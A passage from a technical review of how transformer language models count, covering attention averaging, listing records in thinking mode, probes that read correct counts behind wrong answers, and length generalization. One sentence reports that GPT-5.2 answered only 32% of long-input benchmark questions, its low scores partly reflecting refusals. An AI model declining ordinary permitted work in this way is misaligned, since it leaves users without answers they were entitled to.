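Table columns gave the clearest result. Probes identified the column with at least 98% accuracy, and more than 90% of the variance between the columns' averages lay along one dimension. One dimension also captured most of the variance between the averages for bracket depths, but in the smaller Gemma model the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, so the dimension mostly separated text outside any brackets from text inside them rather than counting depth. The bracket probes were right at least 99% of the time on their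 training examples but only 53–57% on new ones.

Indentation was easy to decode, at about 94% accuracy, but its geometry differed between models. It was almost one-dimensional in Qwen's middle layers, while in the Gemma models the main dimension accounted for only about half the variance. Orders of magnitude took up four or five dimensions and followed no orderly curve in any of the models.

Bassi and Tomar suggest that simple curves arise when a token alone reveals the quantity, as they think it does for brackets and columns. This is hard to accept, because an opening bracket looks the same at depth 1 and depth 5, and the column separator looks the same throughout a row. The number of values could matter more. Bassi and Tomar's tables had only nine columns, which can fit along a line without crowding. In larger tables, Gurnee and colleagues found rippled curves for both rows and columns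 in Haiku. But orders of magnitude also had only nine values, so the number of values doesn't explain every case either.

They also looked for heads that rearrange these representations as boundary heads do. Qwen's heads changed the distances between indentation levels much more than Gemma's did, and the heads with the strongest effect kept the levels roughly in order. Qwen's heads put orders of magnitude out of sequence. Bassi and Tomar examined only the queries, so they can't tell whether any of these heads compares one quantity with another.

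Bassi and Tomar's interventions are weaker evidence than those in Haiku and Llama. In the three dimensions that best separate the values of a quantity, they replaced one token's coordinates with another's. Probe accuracy fell sharply, for example by 49 percentage points for indentation in the smaller Gemma model. But we would expect a probe to fail when the dimensions that separate the values change, and they acknowledge that they didn't test whether the model's output changes too.

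## Counting items in one pass and in written steps

The character count in a line resets at every newline, so Haiku rarely has to count past 150. The count for a question such as "How many customers asked for a refund?" has no such limit, and the items may be scattered across a long text. A model that answers immediately has to count them in a single pass through its layers. In thinking mode, a model writes intermediate steps before its answer, so it can list the items one by one.

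### How an average can hold a count

Counting items is difficult for the same reason as counting the characters in a line, which is that attention averages values instead of adding them. If a head attends evenly to $n$ tokens, and its value is 1 for each of $c$ items and 0 for everything else, it outputs $c/n$. The output is therefore 0.4 both for 8 items among 20 tokens and for 16 among 40. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) points out that repeating a whole text doubles every count but leaves every average the same. The model can recover the count from this head only if it also has a signal for the length of the text.

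A head can avoid this problem by using the first token as a reference, as a NoPE model can do to find its position. If the head gives the first token and all the items the same high score, and everything else a very low one, the first token gets a weight of $1/(c+1)$, however long the text is. Like the NoPE position signal, this weight changes less with each further item:

| Items | Weight on the first token | Drop in weight if there is one more item |
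|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1/6, or 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 1/72, or 0.014 |
| 19 | 0.050 | 1/420, or 0.0024 |
| 99 | 0.010 | 1/10,100, or 0.0001 |

Small errors that wouldn't matter for two items can therefore change the answer for twenty. One source of error is the rest of the text, because softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero. If every other token scores 7 points below an item, each gets about 0.0009 times an item's weight. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the other tokens together weigh almost as much as one item, and in a text of 10,000 tokens, about as much as nine items. To prevent this, the gap between the scores has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

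### From a weight to a number

The feed-forward layer can turn the weight back into a count. To output the count as a number, it must compute the inverse of the weight, and Yehudai and colleagues prove that this takes a layer whose width grows in proportion to the length of the longest text. Each unit in the layer can add one bend to a straight line. The slope changes at every count, so that the slope from 7 items to 8, for example, differs from the slope from 8 to 9. Matching every count exactly therefore takes about one bend per count.

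A language model has an easier task, because it only has to choose among number tokens. Let $x$ be the weight on the first token and $w_k = 1/(k+1)$ the weight expected for $k$ items. The output layer can give each candidate $k$ the score

$$2w_k x - w_k^2$$

which is highest for the $w_k$ closest to $x$. This needs no inverse and no wide layer. But with 7 items, the answer "7" beats "8" by only $(1/72)^2$, or 0.0002. Larger output weights would widen that margin, but they would also magnify any error in $x$.

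Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) found in *Counting in Small Transformers* that trained models can use the first token in this way. Their one-layer models had to report how often each symbol in a sequence occurs, so the answer for A, B, D, D, B, B is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. The sequences had ten symbols from an alphabet of 32. One model with a special first token and only two hidden units in its feed-forward layer got 99.9% right. Its attention to the first token varied with the symbol's count, and changing the first token's contribution changed the predicted count.

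Without the special token, softmax models needed at least 32 hidden units, one for each symbol, because the feed-forward layer had to detect each symbol's direction in the averaged vector and measure its share. That share was enough to determine the count because every sequence had the same length.

### More tokens than dimensions

A share is easy to read off if every token in the vocabulary has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, because the evenly averaged vector is then a histogram of the text. This requires at least as many dimensions as tokens in the vocabulary, and language models usually have far fewer. The directions then overlap, so a count of "tea" also picks up a little of "coffee" and "milk". Yehudai and colleagues prove that if the vocabulary is at least twice as large as the number of dimensions, some texts produce an error of at least the order of $\sqrt{n}$.

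Attention can reduce this interference by filtering out the other tokens before averaging. Behrens and colleagues found that models with softmax handled overlapping directions better, because softmax can reduce the weight of a similar but not identical token to nearly zero.

Yehudai and colleagues also derived a limit for deeper models. Take $N$ copies of one token, followed either by the same token or by one with a very similar vector, and ask how often the last token occurs. The two answers differ by $N$, so the model has to turn a tiny difference in its input into a large one in its output. With $L$ layers, $d$ dimensions and a vocabulary of $m$ tokens, the model's error on at least one such text is no smaller than

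$$\frac{N}{2} - \frac{K^L R}{m^{1/d}-1}$$

where $R$ is the greatest length of a token vector and $K$ limits how much one layer can magnify differences. This rules out very little for a large model. With 32 layers, 4,096 dimensions, a vocabulary of 128,000, $R = 1$ and $K = 2$, the second term is over a trillion, so the formula sets no limit for any text in actual use.

The crowding shows up in small models. Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions, and their counts became less accurate as the vocabulary outgrew the number of dimensions. Extra layers and heads delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. They also tested four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, asking for immediate answers. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse on longer sequences. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training included more code, mathematics or synthetic logic problems, did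 better but also declined.

Transformers can still express counts. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that they can test any condition built from polynomials in the counts, such as whether the square of the number of a's exceeds the number of b's times the number of c's. But training has to find suitable weights, and the computation has to be precise enough.

### Letters inside tokens

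Counting letters adds another difficulty, because the model doesn't receive them separately. Suppose a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". A head that gives equal weight to every token containing an r would count two. For the count to be three, "berry" has to contribute twice as much as "str", so the model must have learned how many r's each token contains. Zhang, Cao and You (2024) found in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* that accuracy varies substantially with how the tokenizer splits the input.

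Writing the word out letter by letter removes this difficulty, since each letter can then be its own token. According to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), earlier research identified explicit reasoning as the reliable remedy for letter counting, rather than larger models or fine-tuning. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) instead gives models one letter per turn, so a single counter updated each turn would give the exact answer.

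A model that gives a wrong count may still have computed the right one, only for later layers to suppress it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes this happening when models count letters.

### Counting records in long passages

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, compared answering immediately with thinking first on a task where tokenization matters little. They inserted 1 to 20 records such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86" into essays by Paul Graham and asked how many records the passage contained. The passages were 1,000 to 20,000 tokens long. Most of the 12 model groups were a single model with thinking switched on or off, but the GLM and Ministral groups each paired two separately trained versions. They tested each group on 30 passages for every combination of count and length.

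In passages of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy without thinking was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. The passages were equally long, so the number of records alone was enough to cause the failure. Thinking raised average accuracy over all counts and lengths by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the group:

| Model | Immediate answer | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.8% | 94.4% |
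| Qwen3-32B | 47.7% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54.8% | 98.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 29.2% | 79.4% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 50.1% | 78.1% |
| Nemotron Nano v2 9B | 17.9% | 60.4% |

Qwen3-4B with thinking did far better than Qwen3-32B without it, so written steps can matter more than an eightfold difference in size.

Even with thinking, accuracy fell as passages grew longer. With five records, Gemma-4-E4B was always right at 1,000 tokens but only 43% of the time at 20,000. At 100,000 tokens, well past the length for which Qwen3-32B was originally trained, thinking could even lower accuracy. When the passage contained a single record, Qwen3-32B gave the right answer 22 times out of 30 without thinking and 14 times with it. In 12 of the 16 failures with thinking, it reached the limit of 4,096 output tokens before answering, often because it kept repeating phrases.

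### Retrieving all the records at once or one by one

Shan and colleagues examined the internals of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B to see why thinking helps. When the models answer without thinking, some attention heads attend to many records at once from the last token before the answer, a pattern the researchers call *broad retrieval*. They found these heads by scoring each one on the share of its attention that falls on records, multiplied by how evenly it covers them. If there are ten records and a head puts 60% of its attention on them, it scores 0.6 when that attention is spread evenly and 0.06 when it all goes to one record.

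When the model thinks before answering, it lists the records. Just before it writes each new entry, some heads attend mostly to the next record in the passage. In one example, a Qwen head gave the next record about 90% of the attention it paid to all ten records. This *targeted retrieval* turns one hard count into a series of searches, each for a single record.

The two modes also differ in how clearly they represent progress. In Qwen3-8B without thinking, a linear probe on the last token of each record predicted the record's index with an R² of 0.91. Because the indices ran from 1 to 10, this R² corresponds to a typical error of about 0.7, which makes neighbouring indices easy to confuse.

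Shan and colleagues averaged the vectors for each index and checked whether new vectors lay closest to the right average. In passages with ten records, this worked for 46% of the records and 98% of the entries in the written list, compared with 10% for guessing. However, they used only lists that were correct, complete and numbered in order, and the written numbers may have made the entries easier to tell apart. The two sets of vectors also came from different layers.

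Their interventions are better evidence of how the models count. When the models answered without thinking, switching off the broad retrieval heads at the last token changed the answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed it by 4.0% and 6.0%. When the models answered with thinking, switching off the targeted retrieval heads raised the rate of failing to list the next record by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 6.7 points for random heads.

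Another experiment tested whether the model keeps track of its progress when it doesn't number the entries. The researchers copied the vectors for a later entry, say the sixth, over those for the fifth. If these vectors encode the model's progress, the model should skip the sixth record and list the seventh. Qwen skipped ahead in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21, and after that they nearly always continued in the right order. When the researchers copied an entry's own vectors back as a control, Qwen skipped ahead in none of the 30 trials and Gemma in two.

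This may not be a counter in the strict sense. The copied vectors also contain the city's name, so the model could be following a rule such as "continue after Seoul" without representing that Seoul was sixth. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Once the list is complete, the model no longer needs the passage. Setting the vectors for the original records to zero left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. Setting the vectors for the written list to zero reduced accuracy to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma.

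Training on lists may be enough to produce targeted retrieval. Shan and colleagues trained two small transformers from scratch to count chosen letters in scrambled Shakespeare. The one that learned to list the letters first reached 95% accuracy and developed targeted retrieval heads, while the other reached 21% and developed broad retrieval heads. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so chance could account for some of the difference.

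### How errors grow with the count

Listing the records makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each one fails independently with probability $\gamma$, the chance of a correct count of $N$ records is

$$(1-\gamma)^N$$

With $\gamma = 0.01$, a model counts 5 records correctly 95% of the time and 20 records 82% of the time. For immediate answers, Shan and colleagues assume instead that the model reads a noisy value and rounds it, and that the noise grows in proportion to the count. The table compares the two, with a noise of 10% of the count as an example:

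| Records | Immediate answer, 10% noise | Written steps, γ = 0.01 | Written steps, γ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 97% | 91% |
| 5 | 68% | 95% | 86% |
| 10 | 38% | 90% | 74% |
| 20 | 20% | 82% | 54% |

Longer passages make each search harder, which raises $\gamma$, and the effect is largest when there are many records, which matches the data. When Shan and colleagues predicted the median accuracy with thinking for counts they had left out, the formula was off by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 15.2 for the immediate-answer formula.

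However, they estimated $\gamma$ from the final answers and didn't measure how often individual searches failed. Their attempts to predict $\gamma$ from passage length were also inaccurate beyond 20,000 tokens. Even the best attempt, fitted to shorter passages, missed Qwen3-32B's accuracy at 25,000 to 100,000 tokens by an average of 44 percentage points.

### Splitting a list and adding the parts

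A model can also count several items per step. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, split lists such as "apple, apple, apple" with vertical bars, asked for the number of items in each part, and then asked for the sum. They tested plain and split lists, with and without written steps. The models are a few generations old:

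| List and answer | Qwen2.5-7B, 11–20 items | Qwen2.5-7B, 41–50 | GPT-4o, 91–100 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, answer only | 38% | 0% | 24% | 20% |
| Plain, with steps | 45% | 0% | 26% | 60% |
| Split, answer only | 20% | 1% | 11% | 79% |
| Split, with partial counts | **95%** | **24%** | **86%** | **91%** |

Steps alone hardly helped Qwen and GPT-4o, although thinking helped a great deal in Shan and colleagues' test. The items may explain the difference. Each city record has its own name, which the model can use to find its place in the passage. Identical apples have no distinguishing names, so the model would have to rely on position or index, which is imprecise in the middle of a list. The prompt also asked the models to count "step by step" without telling them to write out each item.

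Splitting the list without written steps made Qwen and GPT-4o count less accurately. Inside Qwen2.5-7B, the last tokens of each part hold the number of items in that part, and the count starts again after each bar. A model that answers immediately may give the count for the largest part instead of the total. This mistake accounted for 13% of Qwen's errors and 44% of Llama 3 8B's on lists of 11 to 30 items.

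To test whether the model adds up its partial counts, Hasani and colleagues swapped internal vectors between two answers. One had partial counts of 7, 4 and 8, totaling 19, and the other had 5, 6 and 3, totaling 14. After they swapped the vectors for the second part, the totals became 21 and 12, as expected if the 4 and the 6 had changed places.

Most mistakes occurred in the partial counts. Qwen got these right 53% of the time, and its final sum matched them 86% of the time. For GPT-4o the figures were 89% and 100%.

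Hasani and colleagues attribute the limit on immediate answers to the number of layers. The related study *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* found that lower layers encode small counts and that larger counts emerge in higher layers. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) argues that a model that adds items layer by layer eventually runs out of layers. This limit doesn't apply to a head that compares all the items with the first token in parallel, so the number of layers can't be the only obstacle.

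They also argue that splitting removes any fixed upper limit as long as each part is small enough, but their results suggest that other limits remain. Lists of 11 to 20 items had about two parts, so Qwen's 95% accuracy on them means it got each part right about 97% of the time. At that rate, it should count about 86% of lists of 41 to 50 items correctly, since these had about six parts. It counted 24% correctly, and errors in adding up the parts explain only some of the gap. The parts were no larger than before, so the model must have had more trouble counting them or keeping them apart in a longer list.

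### Adding up evidence across a long input

In practice, people often want a model to count items that it first has to interpret. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, OOLONG, that tests this. Its synthetic part joins many short texts, such as text messages or app reviews, into one long input. The model has to determine, for example, how many messages are spam, which label is most common, or whether a label became more frequent after a certain date. Numerical answers get partial credit of $0.75^e$ for an error of $e$, so an answer off by two scores 0.56.

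Scores fall steadily with length:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

The errors of four models tested by Bertsch and colleagues came mostly from failing to find the relevant items and add them up, not from misreading the individual texts. Supplying the correct label with every text raised the models' scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points.

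The formula for written steps helps explain why this is so hard. At 50 tokens per item, an input of 128,000 tokens contains about 2,500 items. Even a model that made a mistake on only one item in a thousand would process them all without an error 8% of the time. Listing every item also takes a lot of output. On 45% of the questions with 256,000-token inputs, Gemini 3 Pro reached its output limit before answering.

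At the same length, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions, while GPT-5 attempted 83%. When GPT-5.2 did answer, it was right more often than GPT-5, 53% of the time compared with 45%, so its low scores partly reflect refusals. GPT-5.2 also did very well on the MRCR retrieval test, which suggests that success at retrieving one item doesn't reliably predict success at adding up thousands.

These are mostly models from 2025. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026) reported that frontier models had still not saturated the synthetic part of OOLONG, and that GPT-5.4's performance began to fall at around 40,000 tokens.

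Software around the model can do some of the work. A recursive language model splits the input and calls itself on the pieces, much as Hasani and colleagues split their lists, and a coding agent can write a program that does the adding. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists GPT-5's scores on OOLONG inputs that averaged 629,000 tokens: 59.2 with the full text, 64.4 as a recursive model and 71.8 as a coding agent.

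Splitting a text can also lower accuracy when a model can already handle the full text. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), having a model call copies of itself on pieces of the text raised DeepSeek v3.2's accuracy on OOLONG from 0% to 42.1%, but lowered Kimi K2's from 86.6% to 60.0%. Both models did worse when those copies could call further copies, because formatting errors and redundant calls accumulated.

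## When the right count is inside the model and the answer is wrong

A model that miscounts may never have computed the right number, or it may have computed it but failed to output it. Several studies from 2026 argue for the second explanation. They report that a linear probe can read the right count from a model's activations while the model gives a wrong one, and they trace the error to the last layers or the output matrix. The probe results are consistent across many models, but in some of the studies the probe could be reading the length of the input instead of the count. Attempts to restore the right answer without further training have also had limited success.

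### Ten apples and the answer "8"

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave small Llama and Qwen models a list of the word "apple" repeated ten times, separated by spaces, and asked how many times it appeared. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, while two larger Qwen models answered correctly. In Llama-3.2-1B, a probe on the prompt's last token still recovered the count with an R² above 0.99 at every layer after the embedding.

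The logit lens suggests that the 8 comes from the feed-forward step of layer 14, where the top number changes from 12 to 8. Venkatesh concludes that this step overwrites a correct count. However, the number it replaced was 12, not 10, and the lens gave the same 12 for lists of 8, 9, 10, 12 and 15 apples. Deleting the step's output changed some answers but didn't uncover the right ones. The answer for ten apples was still 8, the answer for twelve changed from 8 to 16, and the answer for eight changed from 8, which was right, to 7.

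The evidence is better for Llama-3.2-3B, where the feed-forward step of layer 26 writes the 14. Venkatesh replaced this step's output with its average on lists of ten different words, and the answers then stayed close to the true count:

| Number of apples | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the step replaced | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

This model also counted ten apples correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them, or when the question started with "How many times" instead of "Count the number of times". Llama-3.2-1B never got the apples right, but it correctly counted ten copies of the digit 1 or 0. Both models can therefore count to ten in some formats, but a list of repeated words triggers a wrong answer.

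### Count directions and digit rows

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, looks for the cause in the output matrix. This matrix has a row $w_k$ for each digit $k$, and the digit's logit is the dot product of that row with the final vector. If the vector moves a distance $s$ along the direction that encodes the count, the logit changes by

$$s\,|w_k|\cos\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between that direction and the row. In Qwen3-8B the digit rows have an average length of 1.46. For features that the model does output, the cosine is typically about 0.1, so moving 10 units changes the logit by 1.46. For count directions the cosine was at most 0.032, which gives a change of at most 0.47. The average was 0.016, hardly more than the 0.013 for random directions. Models from the Pythia and Mistral families showed the same poor alignment.

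If the digit rows are the problem, retraining them should help. Garcia gave Qwen3-8B passages that mention several kinds of animals, asked how many there were of one kind, and retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9. In another version, Garcia left the rows alone and trained small additions to the query and value matrices in every layer:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Only digits allowed | Free generation |
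|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Nine digit rows retrained | 60.7% | 0% |
| Queries and values adapted | 96.0% | 83.1% |

The retrained rows helped only when the model had to answer with a digit. In free generation, the model tends to start with words such as "Let's see", which new digit rows can't prevent. When Garcia blocked every token except the digits, accuracy recovered to 59.2%. The 83.1% is an average over five runs, which ranged from 71.5% to 89.0% and mixed counting with letter counting and addition. On counting passages alone, accuracy was 94.5% to 97.0%.

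These results don't establish that misaligned rows cause the errors. On everyday sentences about dogs, tools or books, Qwen3-8B counted correctly 88.7% of the time, although its count directions were just as poorly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.015. Adapting the queries and values raised the right digit's median rank at the last layer from about 56,000th to first, but barely changed the alignment at layer 2. Later layers can evidently move the count into a direction that the output matrix reads.

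The extra training may also have taught the model to count better, instead of removing an obstacle to reporting a count it already had. Training also helps outside attention. In a separate comparison with one run each, adapting only the feed-forward layers gave 96.0%, and adapting queries and values gave 63.5%.

Garcia also forced the model to output whatever number the probe read, which gave 98.7% accuracy. This confirms only that the probe is accurate, because the model's choice of digit no longer affects the output. A milder boost to the digits near the probe's estimate left accuracy at 13.2%.

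### Letters in a word

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tested twelve Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on counting how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. The base models were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. Most Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, and the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

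Probes did much better: in Qwen2.5-3B, they read the number of letters in a single token with more than 90% accuracy in the early layers, and the total for a whole word with more than 80% accuracy at the word's last token. At the prompt's last token, where the model produces its answer, their accuracy stayed below 80%. So some of the information is lost or becomes harder to read before the model answers.

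The researchers attribute most of the failure to the last two layers. They used the logit lens to measure how much each component widened the probability gap between the model's answer and the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final attention step added about 9 percentage points, the final feed-forward step added 8, and the previous layer's feed-forward step added 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the effect came from the final feed-forward step, which added 7.5 points. Larger and instruction-tuned models showed a similar pattern.

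But these measurements cover only prompts that the models got wrong. On such prompts the wrong answer has to end up ahead, so some component must favour it even if the model is only guessing. We would need to compare them with prompts that the models got right to tell whether the last layers suppress right answers in particular.

### One task, different errors

Different models make different kinds of counting errors, which suggests that no single cause, such as attention spreading over too many items, explains them all. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven models the same 1,300 prompts asking for the number of items in a list of 3 to 15. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-2-27B often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one. OLMo-2-32B favoured a few numbers, especially 11. When Llama-3.1-70B was wrong on lists of common words,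 its answer was too low 99% of the time.

Splitting items into more tokens didn't make counting harder. All seven models did better on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, although the strings took about four times as many tokens. Post-training seems to strengthen some of these habits. Before instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy was 47 percentage points higher on lists of 10, 12 and 14 common words than on lists of 11, 13 and 15. After tuning, the gap was 77 points.

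For the longer lists of common words, the table compares that model's accuracy with a probe's:

| Items in the list | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B right | 100% | 5% | 75% | 25% | 85% | 0% |
| Probe right | 93% | 85% | 75% | 85% | 88% | 93% |

When the list had 11 items and the researchers supplied the first digit, "1", the model's probability for the second digit was 88.5% for "2" and 11.1% for the correct digit, "1". Across the seven models, probes on the last layer recovered the right count for 85% to 96% of the lists that each model got wrong.

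Ait Hou and colleagues then tried to correct the errors on odd lists by multiplying the output of one late feed-forward step by −0.5. They chose the best layer on half of the errors and tested it on the other half. This corrected 20% of the errors in Qwen2.5-32B and 25% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma-2-27B, although Gemma makes the same kind of mistake. An earlier trial on eight errors had suggested 69% for Gemma, which shows how misleading it is to choose and test a layer on the same few examples.

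Even in Qwen, the change corrected 84 answers but broke 182. The late layer contributes to the errors, but the model also relies on it for right answers.

The models did far better when asked to list the items before answering, with accuracies of 97% to 100% in Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-2-32B. But writing out the list gives a model a second way to count, so this result doesn't show that the models had the right count all along.

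### Could the probe be reading length?

Each extra "apple" makes Venkatesh's prompt one token longer. Venkatesh fitted the probes to only 13 lists, with 3 to 15 apples, so the high R² could come from the last token's position alone. When the list had nine apples and one banana, Qwen2.5-3B answered that it contained ten apples, as it would if it tracked the length of the list.

*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) properly controls for length when testing whether probes can read the number of separate statements in a sentence from its embedding, a vector that represents the whole sentence. The token count alone had a correlation of 0.81 with the correct number, higher than that of two of the three probes. Once the analysis controlled for length, the token count's correlation fell to about zero, while the probes still had correlations of 0.40 to 0.49. The probes therefore read something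 besides length, which their raw scores couldn't have established.

In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) held clip length constant when they asked video models how often an action repeats. Each of their 10,000 synthetic clips lasts four seconds and contains 1 to 20 repetitions of a simple change, such as a disc flashing. A probe on the last layer still recovered the count much more accurately than the models' answers, which clustered on a few numbers.

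The studies' controls address different alternatives:

| Control | What it rules out | What the probe could still read |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels (Garcia; Ait Hou and colleagues) | A probe flexible enough to fit any labels | Length, which shuffling separates from the labels too |
| No word in both training and test data (*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*) | Memorising each word's count | Word length, since longer words tend to repeat letters more |
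| Passage length, spacing and other animals varied separately from the count (Garcia) | Length alone | Other patterns in artificial passages |
| Clips of equal length (Khoshnoodi and Bargal) | Length | Speed, since more repetitions in four seconds are faster |

Garcia's design best answers the length objection for text. One weakness is that many of the probes read an average over all mentions of the animal. If the vector at the $k$-th mention held only the index $k$, the average over $n$ mentions would be $(n+1)/2$, so the averaging would do part of the counting. But Garcia also fitted a probe to the prompt's last token alone, and it had an R² of 0.993. Word length probably doesn't fully explain the letter probes' results either, because it only roughly predicts how often a particular letter occurs.

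The objection to Venkatesh's probes also applies to those of Ait Hou and colleagues, because their common words are mostly single tokens. Their random strings could help test it. In one example, 11 strings take up 49 tokens, so a probe fitted to common words should still output 11 if it reads the number of items rather than tokens.

In another of their tests, a probe fitted to lists of up to 10 items predicted about 10 for every longer list and got none of them right. If the model represented either the number of items or the number of tokens along a straight line, the predictions should have kept rising. A curve, like the one for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, could produce this failure for either quantity, so the test doesn't show which one the probe is reading.

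### Changing the count inside the model

A count that a probe can read may have no effect on the answer, even in a model that makes no errors. In the middle layers of the error-free vision model studied by Huang and Chang, a probe could read the total from the summary token with about 90% accuracy, but replacing that token with one from an image with a different total changed the answer only when done in the final layers. So when a model answers wrongly, finding a readable count that has no effect doesn't explain the error.

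Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, had six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters count long rows of identical items. Probes could read the count at every depth the researchers tried, but moving the last token's vector along the direction the probe had found almost never changed the answer. Copying the entire final-layer vector from another prompt did transfer the first token of that prompt's answer, even when the researchers reset the value along the count direction to what it was before the copy. The answer therefore depends on other parts of the last token's vector.

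Shifting the same direction at the items themselves, in the middle layers, changed the answer in three of the six models. The count may therefore affect the answer in earlier layers and at different positions from those most probes read. Because each added item lengthens the row, the intervention could also have shifted a signal for length.

Ait Hou and colleagues got a similar result. Setting the probe's reading to the right count had no effect. Adding the average difference between the vectors for the right and wrong counts corrected 28% to 43% of the errors on odd lists. But in Gemma-2-27B it also reduced accuracy from 100% to 35% on lists that the model had counted correctly.

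Steering can also fail when a model does use a direction. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, erasing a readable direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, but adding to it did not correct wrong answers. A failed edit therefore does not prove that a count is unused.

Dai and Fan also found a limit to the claim that the right count is inside the model. Each model counted exactly up to some length and then failed abruptly, and beyond that length no probe read the count exactly. Probe readings from the early layers still rose with the count, though more slowly, while readings from the last layer fell. This may be partly because the researchers had fitted the probes to shorter rows. The probe that Ait Hou and colleagues fitted to short lists also failed on longer ones, but a probe fitted to all lengths read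 the longer lists well. Still, the failures on short word lists and on long rows of identical items may have different causes.

### Larger and newer models

The four studies that locate the error in reporting all used open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters, and most of those models are a few generations old. Newer models make few errors on short lists. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 models count lists of up to 20 items with 96% accuracy at 4 billion parameters and 100% at 9 billion. The older Qwen2.5-32B was right on only 5% of lists of 11 common words, though the prompts differ.

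Current closed models still make counting errors on longer inputs. Dai and Fan tested 205 models, and those with a clear limit lost count at a median of 50 identical items. Claude Fable 5 didn't lose count until 317. Turning on thinking mode didn't raise the median.

Outside researchers can't probe closed models, but they can change the format of the answer they ask for. Beyond its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash often gave a number exactly 100 too low. This happened in 32 of 47 errors when it answered in ordinary digits, in 31 of 62 when it answered in words, and in 42 of 58 when it put spaces between the digits. If the model lost the hundred while writing out the number, changing the format should have removed the error. It didn't, so the model probably loses the hundred earlier, perhaps in the reasoning it writes before the answer.

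## Why rules learned on short inputs fail on long ones

The models that Dai and Fan tested counted rows of identical items exactly up to some length and then failed abruptly. A general rule for counting should keep working beyond that length. Length generalization means staying correct on inputs longer than those seen in training. A model with RoPE or NoPE can compute an output for a text of any length, but it generalizes only if that output is still correct.

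Researchers usually study this problem in small transformers that they train from scratch, because they then know exactly which lengths the model has seen. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a model to count from one number to another, so that given 2 and 5 it would write 2, 3, 4, 5. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, it could write sequences of 100 almost perfectly. But the training sequences started and ended anywhere between 0 and 155, so only the length was new. The model never had to count past the largest number it had practised, which would test inductive counting, the ability to go from n to n + 1 indefinitely. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* notes that Chang and Bisk (2024) found limits to how well models generalise in counting.

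### New positions, diluted attention and shortcuts

A model can fail on a long input simply because the input contains positions that never occurred in training. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) trained a single attention head to copy the second-to-last token. They trained it on texts of 8 to 16 tokens and tested it on texts of up to 48. With a learned position table, accuracy fell from 100% at the training lengths to about 7% at longer ones, hardly better than the 5% expected from guessing.

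In a text of 20 tokens, the head has to attend from position 20 to position 19. No training text reached either position, so their rows in the table contain nothing about the task. The head instead attended to one of the first 16 positions. Stretching the trained rows over the longer text didn't help, and neither did reusing the last trained row.

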